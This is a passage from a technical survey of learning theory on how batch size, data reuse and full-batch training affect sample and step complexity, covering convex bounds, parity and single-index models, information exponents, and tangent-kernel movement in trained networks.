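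Acceleration helps most while the weights stay close to their starting values. An accelerated method combines each gradient with momentum from earlier steps, and with exact gradients its error after T steps falls as 1/T² instead of 1/T. With batches of size b and n examples in total, the b/n term in the bound becomes b²/n², while the noise term stays at 1/√n. For a million examples, the batch size at which the two terms are equal rises from 1,000 to about 32,000, and the number of steps falls from 1,000 to about 32. If the best risk is zero, the method of Cotter and colleagues needs about 1/(ε√b) steps to reach error ε, with a floor of about 1/√ε steps. Above that floor, batches of 100 reduce the steps tenfold, while plain SGD gains nothing. These figures ignore constants, which are in the hundreds in their refined theorem. The theorem also applies only from 783 steps on and requires projecting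 the weights onto a bounded set.

Until recently it was unclear whether momentum helps when each step uses one fresh example and the loss is not quadratic. *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction* (Chen, Ding and Fang, 2026) gives an algorithm for linear models with smooth, strongly convex losses. It reduces the number of examples needed before the risk starts to approach its minimum, while keeping the number needed to average out the noise at its optimal order.

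The accelerated method saves examples when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. For Gaussian inputs and squared loss, standard methods need about κ examples in the early phase, where κ is three times the total variance of the inputs divided by their smallest variance in any direction. The accelerated method needs about √(κ·3d) + 3d, where d is the input dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term for a misspecified model. Suppose half of 100 directions have variance 1 and half have variance 0.0001. Standard methods then need about 1.5 million examples in this phase, and the accelerated method needs about 21,000. Chen and colleagues note that their framework also accommodates mini-batches.

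### Parallel gradients without smoothness

A better algorithm might still use large batches to save steps when the loss has kinks. In the 1990s Arkadi Nemirovski proposed a model for studying this question. An algorithm minimises a convex, Lipschitz function on the unit ball in rounds. In each round it can evaluate the function and its gradient at many points at once, up to any fixed power of the dimension, and only the number of rounds counts. Gradient descent uses one point per round and takes about 1/ε² rounds to get within ε of the minimum.

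Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, proved that no randomised algorithm does substantially better, as long as the number of rounds is below about the square root of the dimension. The proof hides N random perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_N in the function

f(x) = maxᵢ (⟨vᵢ, x⟩ − iγ).

The small offsets γ put the directions in order. In high dimension, a point chosen independently of a random direction is almost perpendicular to it, and this holds for all the points in a large round at once. The maximum therefore falls on a direction already revealed or on the next one in order, so each round reveals at most one new direction, however many gradients it contains. The minimum is at most −1/√N, and an algorithm can't get near it until the rounds have revealed most of the directions, so the error after N rounds is still of order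 1/√N.

With Nemirovski's function alone, the argument works until the number of rounds reaches about the cube root of the dimension. Balkanski and Singer reached the same limit in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) and acknowledged how close their work was to his. Bubeck and colleagues raised the limit to about the square root of the dimension by adding a second function that hides the directions from any query far from the origin. With more rounds than that, parallelism helps. For ε = 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, gradient descent takes 10,000 rounds. A method by Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright takes about 1,000 by averaging gradients at randomly shifted points, which smooths the function. The method of Bubeck and colleagues takes about 460, ignoring logarithms.

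For a network, the dimension is the number of weights, so the lower bound applies to runs of T steps only if the network has more than about T² weights. The worked example takes 40,000 steps, so the bound would require about 1.6 billion weights, but the network has only 80,000. The result still explains why a proof that uses only convexity and a bounded gradient, as Daniely's does, can't show a saving from larger batches in networks of every size. It doesn't contradict the saving derived above from evenly spread inputs, because the hard function hides its directions, whereas the gradient on an example reveals that example's whole feature vector.

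Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, extended the limits to other ways of measuring distance and to smooth functions. Mini-batches still help with smooth losses because they bring noisy gradients close to exact ones. Their theorem shows that, in high dimension, computing many exact gradients per round adds very little beyond that.

Network losses are not convex, but with smooth activations and a Lipschitz loss they are weakly convex, meaning that adding a suitable multiple of the squared length of the weights makes them convex. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that parallel queries don't reduce the order of the number of rounds for this class either. Finding an approximately stationary point takes on the order of ρG²Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where G bounds the slope, ρ measures the departure from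 convexity and Δ is the initial excess. The proof requires a dimension of order (G/ε)¹⁴, which is 10¹⁴ for G/ε = 10, so it leaves open whether parallel queries reduce the order for networks of practical size.

### Full-batch descent on a fixed training set

The SGD bounds so far assume fresh examples at every step. On a fixed training set, full-batch gradient descent (GD) has no sampling noise, yet it can do much worse than SGD on new data.

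*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) constructs convex Lipschitz problems in which the excess risk of GD after T steps of size η is at least of order η√T + 1/(ηT), the same worst-case rate as for repeated passes of SGD. GD therefore needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess risk of ε. With 10,000 examples, SGD reaches an error of order 0.01 in 10,000 steps. With the best step size, GD reaches only order 0.1 in the same number of steps and needs about 100 million to reach order 0.01. At the usual step size of 1/√T, GD's excess risk stays above a positive constant however large T is.

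In Amir, Koren and Livni's construction, each example is a string of random bits z, one per coordinate, and the loss contains the sum of z(k)w(k)² over all coordinates k. If there are enough coordinates, some of them have the bit 0 in every training example. Moving the weights along such a coordinate does not increase the training loss, but a new example has the bit 1 half the time, so a move of length 1 adds 1/2 to the population risk. The loss also contains a maximum over coordinates, whose kinks make GD move along a new coordinate at every step. They arrange the terms of this maximum so that GD picks coordinates whose bit is 0 in every training example. T steps of size η in perpendicular directions move the weights a distance of η√T. One-pass SGD avoids this problem because each gradient comes from an example that had no influence on the current weights.

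Adding a penalty on the length of the weights doesn't help GD here. In *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, Amir, Carmon and colleagues (2021) proved the 1/ε⁴ lower bound for every method that uses the training set only through the exact gradient and value of the average loss. This includes methods with momentum, adaptive step sizes or added noise that doesn't depend on the data. In terms of n, such a method needs n² steps of n gradients each, while SGD needs n gradients in total. For 1,000 examples, that is a billion gradients for the full-batch method and a thousand for SGD.

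Both constructions need a number of dimensions exponential in n. For 100 examples, the first requires more than 10³¹ dimensions. Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023), in *Select without Fear*, called such an example unreasonable for this reason. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, then removed the exponential requirement by showing that GD with the usual step size can have excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n, where d is the number of weights. GD can therefore fail as soon as d is comparable to n, and this rate is no better than that of the worst algorithm that minimises the training loss. However, for losses with slope up to 4, the theorem's lower bound on excess risk never exceeds about seven millionths, so it establishes how the worst case grows but not that GD fails by an amount anyone would notice in practice.

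### Why linear prediction escapes

The hard problems above rely on losses that depend on the weights in complicated ways. In a linear model, the loss depends on the weights v only through the number ⟨v, Ψ(x)⟩. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, proved that for such models, with any convex Lipschitz loss, full-batch GD with early stopping reaches excess risk ε with about 1/ε² examples and 1/ε² steps, up to logarithms, without needing a penalty or projection.

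The proof bounds the gap between training loss and population risk for all weights in a region at once (uniform convergence). For linear models with features of length at most 1, the expected largest gap over a ball of radius K is at most 2LK/√n, provided the ball's centre doesn't depend on the training set. The weights can travel a distance of order n^(1/4) in n steps of size 1/√n, so a ball around the starting weights that is large enough to contain them only gives a bound of order n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples.

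Amir, Livni and Srebro instead centre the ball on the path that GD would take on the population risk. Nobody can compute that path, but it is the same for every training set, which is all the proof needs. They show that after t steps the actual weights lie within about

ηLt/√n + ηL√t

of it, up to logarithms. With T = n steps of size 1/(L√n), each term is at most 1, so K is a constant and the gap is of order L/√n.

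This result covers the lazy regime, including the linear model behind Daniely's theorem. Unlike his theorem, it bounds the risk on new data when training reuses a fixed set of samples. It carries over to the network itself only if the network's weights follow the same path as the linear model's. This can hold for the logistic loss if the output weights are large enough, but it may not hold for the hinge loss.

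Even so, n steps of GD take n² gradients, and SGD reaches the same order of error with n gradients. GD can take longer steps when the loss is smooth. Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, proved that for smooth convex losses √n full-batch steps are enough for an excess risk of order 1/√n, the same step count that Zhou and colleagues need for their lazy networks. For a million examples, that means 1,000 steps and a billion gradients. Mini-batch SGD with b = 1,000 also takes 1,000 steps in the table above but computes a million gradients, so at this accuracy the full batch saves no steps and computes a thousand times as many gradients.

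### Stability of mini-batch SGD on reused data

The usual practice of drawing mini-batches repeatedly from one training set lies between using single examples and using the full batch. Lei, Sun and Liu (2023) analysed the stability of this method for smooth convex losses in *Stability and Generalization for Minibatch SGD and Local SGD*. Their algorithm draws each batch at random with replacement.

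Over T steps, a given example appears about Tb/n times, and each appearance moves the weights by an amount proportional to η/b. Its expected influence is therefore about ηT/n, whatever the batch size. The number of appearances also fluctuates by about √(Tb/n), which adds an influence of about η√T/√(nb). A larger batch reduces only this added influence.

When the best risk F(v*) is at least 1/n, the excess risk is of order √(F(v*)/n) after about n/b steps, as long as b is at most √(nF(v*))/(2β). With a million examples, β = 1 and a best risk of 1, the largest allowed batch is 500, which reduces training to about 2,000 steps. If the best risk is 0.01, the limit is 50 and training takes about 20,000 steps, but the excess risk is ten times smaller. If the best risk is below 1/n, the excess risk is of order 1/n after n steps and a larger batch doesn't reduce the number of steps, as Cotter and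 colleagues had found for fresh data. The limit on batch size has the same form for reused data as for fresh data, and Lei, Sun and Liu describe their result as the first such linear speed-up in test error for general convex problems.

They also cover non-convex losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the training gradient is at least 2μ times the excess training loss. To reach an excess risk of order 1/(nμ), increasing the batch size up to √n/μ reduces the number of steps in proportion, down to about √n/μ. For μ = 0.1 and a million examples, that is 10,000 steps with batches of 10,000. Earlier work showed that some wide networks satisfy the condition, but μ depends on the network and the data, and a small μ weakens every part of the result.

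For smooth convex losses with slope at most L, the gap between training loss and population risk barely depends on how the batches are chosen. *Select without Fear*, by Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias, shows that the gap is at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes, where n is the number of training examples. This holds for every batch schedule chosen without using the data, including random batches, fixed cyclic orders and the full batch. The paper also proves a worst-case lower bound a quarter as large, so for given step sizes the choice of schedule can change the worst-case gap by at most a factor of four. With L = 1 and a million examples, the gap is at most 0.002 for both 1,000 steps of size 1 and a million steps of size 0.001, because the step sizes add up to 1,000 in each case.

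In the subtitle of their paper, *Almost All Mini-Batch Schedules Generalize Optimally*, "generalize" refers only to this gap. An algorithm that never updates its weights has a gap of zero but learns nothing. The schedule still affects how fast the training loss falls, and therefore the excess risk. Smoothness is also essential, because without it the gap for GD can grow like η√T, as in the construction of Amir, Koren and Livni.

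For smooth non-convex losses, Nikolakakis et al. show that the full batch is essentially the best schedule for the generalisation gap, but only with step sizes that shrink like 1/t. After a million steps, the sum of these step sizes is only about 14 times the first step, so the weights may barely have moved by the time the guarantee applies.

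## When does batch size change what a network can learn?

In the lazy regime, the kernel determines which functions a network can learn efficiently, and the batch size affects only the number of steps and examples. Once the network learns features, a larger batch can do more than average out noise near a convex minimum. It can also make the useful part of the gradient detectable early in training, when that part can be too weak to detect with a small batch.

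### Why a fixed kernel needs about d² examples for XOR

The usual test problem is XOR. The inputs are uniform on the corners of the cube {±1}^d, and the label depends on two unknown coordinates. For example, y = −x₁x₂ is +1 when the two coordinates differ and −1 when they agree. Daniely's theorem requires on the order of d²/ε² examples for this task.

No kernel chosen in advance can improve on the factor of d². A kernel method trained on n examples outputs a combination of n functions, one per training input. These functions don't depend on the labels, so they span the same n-dimensional space whichever pair of coordinates matters. The products of the d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs are orthogonal functions on the cube, so this space can capture at most a fraction 2n/(d(d − 1)) of a product's variance, averaged over the pairs. In 1,000 dimensions there are 499,500 pairs, so with 100,000 examples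 a kernel method leaves at least 80% of the variance unexplained on average. Explaining half of it takes at least about 250,000 examples.

The labels identify the pair much sooner, since a few dozen noise-free examples are enough to rule out every other pair. SGD from a random start treats all directions alike, and any method that does so needs about d examples. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary mini-batch SGD needs hardly more than that.

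### Mini-batch SGD on XOR

Glasgow's theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with the logistic loss, updating both layers at the same time and using a fresh batch at every step. The batch size must be at least d·log^C(d), where C is a constant, and the width can be anything from log^C(d) to d^C. With a step size of 1/log^C(d), the population risk comes close to zero at some point within C·log^(C+1)(d) steps. At the minimum batch size, training therefore uses at most d times a power of log d examples. Since C is unspecified, the theorem gives no numbers for a particular d.

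The proof tracks individual neurons. While the network's output is small, the slope of the loss is about −y on every example, so the neurons evolve almost independently. Each input consists of the two relevant coordinates z and the remaining coordinates ξ. Flipping the sign of z doesn't change the label, so if ξ alone determines whether a neuron is active, the inputs (z, ξ) and (−z, ξ) change its weights on z by opposite amounts, which cancel. The changes fail to cancel only when z determines whether the neuron is active, which happens with probability proportional to the neuron's current weight on z.

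The useful component of the weights therefore grows in proportion to its own size. Neurons with positive output weights grow along (1, −1) in the two relevant coordinates, and those with negative output weights grow along (1, 1). The growth rate is about 0.4 per unit of training time (steps multiplied by step size). A random neuron starts with about 1/√d of its length in the useful direction, so in 1,000 dimensions the useful component needs about 9 units of time to grow as large as the rest of the neuron's weight vector.

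By the same calculation, the useful part of the first gradient is distinguishable from the noise in a single step only if the batch size b is at least of order d. Relative to the size of the output weight, the useful part is of order 1/√d. Each example adds random noise of up to 1 to every coordinate, and averaging b examples reduces that noise to about 1/√b.

In the second phase of training, the output is no longer small. A neuron with a strong signal has a larger output weight, which makes its hidden weights grow faster, which in turn increases the output weight. These neurons eventually dominate the network, so it is enough for at least a tenth of the neurons to pick up the signal for each of the four combinations of the two coordinates. Glasgow's argument would fail with fixed output weights, since the other neurons might then grow just as fast.

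Glasgow leaves the case of batch size 1 open. A full-batch version would also need a new proof, because the training gradient is uniformly close to the population gradient only with at least order d² examples. Drawing a fresh batch at each step avoids that requirement.

Taheri and colleagues obtain a simpler result by changing the network. Their two-layer network has the quadratic activation z², fixed output signs aᵢ = ±1 and the linear loss −y·h(x). With the label y = x₁x₂ and a step size equal to the width m, one step on a batch changes the hidden weights w of a neuron with output sign a to

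w + a · (average of y⟨w, x⟩x over the batch).

The expected value of that average is (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0). For a = +1, a step therefore replaces both w₁ and w₂ with w₁ + w₂, which doubles the component along (1, 1) and removes the component along (1, −1). The other coordinates stay the same on average. A component that starts at about 1/√d reaches about √d after log₂ d steps, or roughly ten steps when d = 1,000.

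The theorem requires batches of d·log¹⁴(d) examples. In 100 dimensions, log¹⁴(d) is about two billion, which is far larger than d. In the experiments of Taheri and colleagues, batches of 3d to 6d examples were enough at a width of 20, and the number of steps grew with log d. At 6d per batch, ten steps in 1,000 dimensions use 60,000 examples, about a quarter of what a kernel method needs to explain half of the variance.

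The width m can stay constant as d grows, but the guarantee is then weaker. One term in the failure probability is e^(−m/16), which is about 29% at a width of 20 and 0.2% at a width of 100.

### The information exponent

XOR is a degree-2 problem. To study harder problems, theorists usually switch to Gaussian inputs and let the label depend on one unknown direction u, so that y = g(⟨u, x⟩), which they call a single-index model. The difficulty for one-pass SGD depends on the expansion of g in Hermite polynomials. The first four are

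z,  z² − 1,  z³ − 3z  and  z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

Hermite polynomials are orthogonal when z is a standard Gaussian variable. The information exponent ℓ, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced in 2021, is the degree of the first non-constant Hermite polynomial that appears in g. From here on, ℓ denotes this exponent instead of the loss. The function z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so its exponent is 1. The function z³ − 3z has exponent 3, even though both are cubics, and z⁴ − 6z² + 3 has exponent 4.

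Suppose a single neuron with unit weight vector w has to learn the direction u. Their overlap s = ⟨w, u⟩ starts at about 1/√d. Degree-j Hermite polynomials along two directions with overlap s have correlation sʲ, so near the start the neuron's output correlates with the label in proportion to s^ℓ. The pull towards u is the slope of this correlation, which is of order s^(ℓ−1). In 100 dimensions, s starts at about 0.1, so the initial pull is about 0.1 for ℓ = 2 and 0.001 for ℓ = 4.

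The gradient on one example has a length of about √d, nearly all of it noise. A step of size η therefore adds a random displacement of squared length about η²d. Rescaling w to length 1 afterwards shrinks the overlap by a factor of about 1 − η²d/2, while the pull adds ηs^(ℓ−1). The overlap grows only if η is below about s^(ℓ−2)/d, which is d^(−ℓ/2) at the start. At that step size the relative gain per step is about d^(−(ℓ−1)), so the neuron needs about

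d^(ℓ−1) steps, with one fresh example each.

For ℓ = 4 and d = 100, the step size is 0.0001 and the neuron needs about a million examples. It needs about d·log d examples for ℓ = 2 and d for ℓ = 1. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, or roughly 100 million for degree 4 and d = 100.

These examples only achieve weak recovery, meaning that they bring the overlap up to a constant that doesn't depend on d. Learning the rest of the target then takes about d more examples, up to logarithmic factors, so for ℓ above 2 nearly all of the examples are needed to find the direction.

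For many years the matching lower bounds covered only modified versions of SGD or assumed noise unlike that in real gradients. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that standard single-example SGD also needs at least about d^(ℓ−1) examples when ℓ ≥ 2, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a number times the input x. If these numbers were constants, the weights would follow a random walk in d dimensions, and their overlap with u would stay near 1/√d. In real training the numbers depend on the examples and on earlier steps, but Barzilai and Shamir show that the weights still behave like a random walk as long as rare, very large gradients don't dominate. The result covers networks of any depth whose first layer is linear in the input.

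They expect the bound on the number of examples to hold at larger batch sizes too, with only the number of steps falling.

### How large a useful batch can be

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, calculated how much a larger batch can reduce the number of steps. Their theorem covers a single neuron trained on Gaussian inputs with fresh batches and the squared loss. Averaging b gradients divides the squared length of the noise by b, so the step size can be b times larger and the overlap grows b times faster. Training therefore takes about d^(ℓ−1)/b steps, and the total number of examples stays at about d^(ℓ−1).

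This works until the step size reaches about 1, at b = d^(ℓ/2). An update with gradient g and step size γ multiplies the part along w by 1 − γ⟨g, w⟩, which becomes erratic when γ is large. Beyond this batch size, the step size must therefore stay at about 1, so larger batches use more examples without saving any steps.

The problem arises because the gradient of the squared loss contains the neuron's own output. The gradient of the correlation loss, 1 − y·h(x), does not. Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that SGD on the correlation loss keeps the proportional saving for batches up to nearly d^(ℓ−1).

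For ℓ = 4 and d = 100, without constants and logarithms, the numbers are as follows.

| Loss | Batch size b | Step size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared | 1 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| squared | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| squared | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| squared | 100,000 | 1 | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| correlation | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

A single giant step can also find the direction, but it takes a batch of about d^ℓ examples, or 100 million in this case.

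With a million examples, the useful batch size is 10,000, ten times the 1,000 in the smooth convex bound with unit constants. When ℓ is at most 2, batch sizes up to about d already reduce the number of steps to order log d or less, so the correlation loss has no advantage.

The correlation loss is useful only for finding the direction. In simulations with ℓ = 3, training with it left the initial plateau sooner than training with the squared loss but then stalled, because the minimum of the correlation loss is not the target function. Arnaboldi and colleagues suggest switching to the squared loss after the plateau. Their theorem also assumes that the overlap starts with the right sign when ℓ is odd, which is true of half of random starts. They argue from simulations that wider networks and targets with several directions behave in the same way.

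### Updating twice on the same batch

The d^(ℓ−1) count applies when SGD uses the label only through its correlation with functions of the input. The best possible count for methods with this restriction is about d^(ℓ/2), or 10,000 examples for ℓ = 4 and d = 100. A version of SGD with a smoothed loss reaches this count.

A transformed label can be much easier to learn from. For example, y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, with z = ⟨u, x⟩, has information exponent 4, but y² has information exponent 2 because its Hermite expansion contains z² − 1. The generative exponent of a target is the smallest information exponent among all transformations of its label. It is 2 for this target, because y is an even function of z and so no transformation of y has a linear term in its Hermite expansion. It is 1 for z³ − 3z, because the Hermite expansion of the label's cube has a linear term.

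Nobody has to know the right transformation, because reusing a batch produces it automatically. Suppose SGD takes one step of size η on a single example with the correlation loss. The neuron's input on that same example changes from ⟨w, x⟩ to about

⟨w, x⟩ + ηd·y·σ′(⟨w, x⟩),

because ‖x‖² is about d. A second gradient on the same example is −y times σ′ at the new input, times x. Expanding σ′ around the old input gives a term in y, a term in ηd·y², and higher powers. The second update therefore pulls w towards u through the squared label as well as through the label itself.

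Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, prove that with this scheme a single neuron finds the direction of any polynomial target with about d·log²(d) Gaussian examples. For the quartic above in 100 dimensions, that is about 2,000 examples instead of a million, again ignoring constants. Similar results hold for targets that depend on several directions, but some functions remain hard, including products of the signs of several coordinates.

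*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) showed that reuse helps only if the first of the two steps is long enough. The term in y² has size ηd relative to the term in y, so a tiny η makes it negligible, and the information exponent again determines how many examples are needed. By the earlier overlap calculation, the quartic target needs about d/c² examples, where c = ηd, up to a logarithm and until that exceeds d³. In 100 dimensions this means about 100 examples at η = 0.01, 10,000 at η = 0.001 and a million at η = 0.0001, which is no better than a single pass.

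This may explain why the best known guarantees for full-batch gradient flow, which reuses all the data but takes infinitesimally small steps, still depend on the information exponent.

Tsiolis and colleagues also obtain the y² term without a second gradient step on the hidden weights. They update the output weight first, with a large step size, and then the hidden weights. The first update adds a multiple of y to the output weight, so the hidden gradient, which is proportional to the output weight times y, contains y². With the squared loss, the method needs a nearly linear number of examples when the squared label has information exponent 1 or 2.

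Both methods benefit from transforming the label, and a one-pass method with a suitably changed loss gets the same benefit. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, looked for a benefit of full-batch training that label transformations can't explain. They studied targets close to y = ⟨u, x⟩². This function is even, so its generative exponent is 2, and one-pass SGD needs about d·log d examples however the labels are transformed.

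Full-batch training doesn't help for the exact square. With the correlation loss and w held at length 1, gradient flow is a power iteration on the matrix (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, so w converges to its leading eigenvector. The largest of n labels is about 2·ln n, and that example alone adds an eigenvalue of order d·ln(n)/n. The signal's eigenvalue is a constant, so outliers hide the direction u unless n is at least of order d·log d. Truncating the square in both the target and the network removes the outliers, and full-batch training then succeeds with order d examples. With the squared loss and a small starting point, it recovers u exactly in the limit after about log d steps.

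The gain is a factor of log d, which is about 4.6 in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. The lower bound for one-pass SGD also assumes step sizes of at most order 1/d. Kovačević and colleagues note that a bound for every batch size and schedule would be hard to prove.

### Targets with several hidden directions

A multi-index model is a target that depends on r directions of the d-dimensional input, and a network has to find all of them. Any method needs at least order d examples. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent on a standard two-layer network comes close to this minimum. For polynomial targets on Gaussian inputs, it needs d^(1+o(1)) examples and d^(2+o(1)) time, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as d grows. The running time is also nearly optimal, because reading d examples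 of d numbers each already takes d² time.

Their method trains the hidden layer first and then the output weights. Near the start, each neuron again performs a power iteration, now on the average of ℓᵢ′xᵢxᵢᵀ, where ℓᵢ′ is the slope of the loss on example i when the network's output is zero. The loss therefore acts as the label transformation. The r directions correspond to large eigenvalues of this matrix, and the sampling noise to smaller ones. Stopping the first stage too early leaves the noise in place, while running it too long makes every neuron converge to the strongest direction, so the network loses the others. The right stopping time grows with d, so a constant number of steps cannot succeed.

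The result requires the chosen loss to make all r directions visible in this matrix. That excludes targets where the network can find one direction only after it has learned another. The activation must also be smooth and flat at zero, which rules out the ReLU.

### Which results cover bounded inputs

The theorems in this section differ in their inputs as well as in their use of the data.

| Result | Inputs | Use of data | Examples, up to logarithms |
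|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, XOR | cube | fresh batches of about d | d |
| Taheri and colleagues, XOR | cube | fresh batches of about d | d |
| Arnaboldi and colleagues, one pass | Gaussian | fresh batches up to d^(ℓ/2) | d^(ℓ−1), for ℓ ≥ 2 |
| Arnaboldi and colleagues, two updates | Gaussian | each example twice | d, for polynomials |
| Kovačević and colleagues | Gaussian | full batch | d, for a truncated square |
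| Zhang and colleagues | Gaussian | gradient descent by layer | d^(1+o(1)), for polynomials |

Gaussian inputs are unbounded, but in high dimension their length barely varies. In 100 dimensions it is typically within about 7% of √d, so a rescaled Gaussian input closely resembles a uniform point on the sphere. The heuristic calculations above therefore carry over to the sphere, but the proofs don't automatically carry over.

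The cube differs more because a single coordinate takes only the values +1 and −1, so every function of it is linear and z² − 1 is zero. Hard targets on the cube are products of k coordinates, called k-sparse parities, and k plays the role of the information exponent. XOR is the case k = 2. The general lower bound of Barzilai and Shamir allows any mean-zero inputs with light tails and nearly constant length, so it covers both settings.

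### Batch size and gradient precision

Parities also test a more basic limit on mini-batch SGD. A statistical-query algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ over the data distribution, to within some tolerance, without seeing individual examples. Gradient descent looks similar, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples. Theorists therefore often use lower bounds for statistical queries to predict what SGD can't learn.

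In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy of this prediction depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ of the gradients. Their inputs are strings of bits, and they clip every entry of the batch gradient to between −1 and 1, then round it to a multiple of ρ. If bρ is below 1/8, mini-batch SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, and the network has polynomial size if that algorithm runs in polynomial time. If bρ² exceeds a constant times log(Tp/δ), where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights and δ the allowed loss in accuracy, SGD can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can learn.

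The imitation works by recovering individual examples from batch averages. If φ takes only the values 0 and 1, its average over the batch is a multiple of 1/b, so the algorithm can recover the exact number of examples with φ = 1 when rounding errors are below half that spacing. The algorithm first counts how many examples in a batch have a 1 in their first bit and picks 0 or 1 at random, in proportion to the counts. It extends this prefix bit by bit on fresh batches until exactly one example in the batch matches, then reads that example's remaining bits. Abbe and colleagues design networks whose gradients compute these averages, and a step of gradient descent stores the results in the weights.

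When the batch size b is very large, a batch average differs from the population average by about 1/√b. This is smaller than the rounding precision ρ, so rounding removes all information about the individual examples.

With ten bits of precision, ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, so batches of up to 127 allow the imitation. The restriction to statistical queries applies only once b is at least on the order of a million times a logarithm. Between these two sizes, nobody knows what mini-batch SGD can do. For full-batch gradient descent, the condition becomes nρ < 1/8, where n is the size of the whole training set. The proof therefore allows low-precision training to use any amount of data with small batches, but not with the full batch.

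However, these networks are very different from those that people train. Their initial weights encode the algorithm to imitate, and Abbe and colleagues say that modern deep learning doesn't behave like their constructions. The theorem shows that no general argument can limit small-batch SGD to what statistical-query algorithms can learn, but it doesn't show that a standard network can learn more.

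### Parities on standard networks

For a parity of k out of d coordinates, individual examples are far more useful than averages. With noise-free labels, Gaussian elimination finds the relevant coordinates in polynomial time, and about k·log d examples contain enough information to identify them. A statistical-query algorithm, which uses only averages, needs on the order of d^k queries. On the cube, the product of one set of coordinates has zero correlation with the product of any other set, so a guess with k − 1 of the k coordinates correct looks no better than a random guess. Reusing a batch doesn't help either, because the label takes only two values, so any function of it is linear in the label.

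Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained standard networks on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 out of d = 10, 20 or 30 bits. They used fresh batches of 1 to 1,024 examples and 15 configurations, including ReLU networks 10 to 1,000 neurons wide. For each combination of settings, at least 20% of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one of four step sizes. The number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k, close to the limit for statistical queries. Small batches therefore worked, but the results don't suggest that they gave access to a faster method such as Gaussian elimination.

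The error stayed near 50% for most of training and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the population gradient slightly favours the relevant coordinates from the start, and that SGD amplifies this preference long before the error changes. They also found evidence that SGD was not searching at random. None of a million runs finished especially early, whereas a random search would sometimes do so by chance. The finishing time also depended mostly on the initial weights, and hardly on which examples SGD drew.

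Batch size mattered more for networks with little spare capacity. ReLU networks with k neurons, the minimum for representing the parity, trained reliably only with batches of at least 16, as did small transformers. For ordinary two-layer networks, Barak and colleagues prove success only with batches of d^(O(k)) examples, in a number of steps that doesn't grow with d. Their proof for any batch size, including 1, covers an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions of the input, and bounds the number of steps by d^(O(k)).

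*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reduces the batch to about d^(k−1) for a two-layer network whose width depends only on k. The algorithm, sign SGD, uses only the sign of each gradient entry and needs on the order of k·log d steps. For k = 2 this gives about d examples, as in Glasgow's theorem.

SGD can train specially constructed networks to learn parities that no statistical-query algorithm can learn efficiently, so a statistical-query lower bound can't settle what SGD does on standard networks. Barzilai and Shamir instead analyse SGD directly. They prove that single-example SGD on two-layer networks can't learn periodic functions of one direction, which extend parities to continuous inputs, in any number of steps polynomial in d.

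## Do trained networks behave like the networks in the theorems?

The guarantees for the lazy regime assume that the tangent kernel stays almost fixed during training. In standard image classifiers, the kernel starts to change within the first epoch, and the trained network often improves faster with additional data than a predictor that uses the initial kernel.

### How far the tangent kernel moves

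Weight movement is a poor test of lazy training. In a wide network each weight moves little, but the output can change a lot because so many small changes add up. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) makes this point about the infinite-width limit and argues that one can recover learned features even there. A more direct test is to compute the kernel matrix on a fixed set of images at several points in training and compare the results.

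Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, did this for ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They defined the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine similarity of their entries, so proportional matrices are at distance zero. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then at a slow, constant speed, even when they kept the step size fixed.

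To find out whether the change matters, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally for some number of epochs, replaced it with its linear approximation at the current weights, and trained the linear model from there. Switching at the start corresponds to the lazy regime. Switching after three or four epochs instead cut the error by at least two thirds. After 30 to 90 epochs of a 200-epoch run, the linear model did as well as the fully trained network. Even at a very low step size, ordinary training still beat the linear model if the switch came in the first few epochs.

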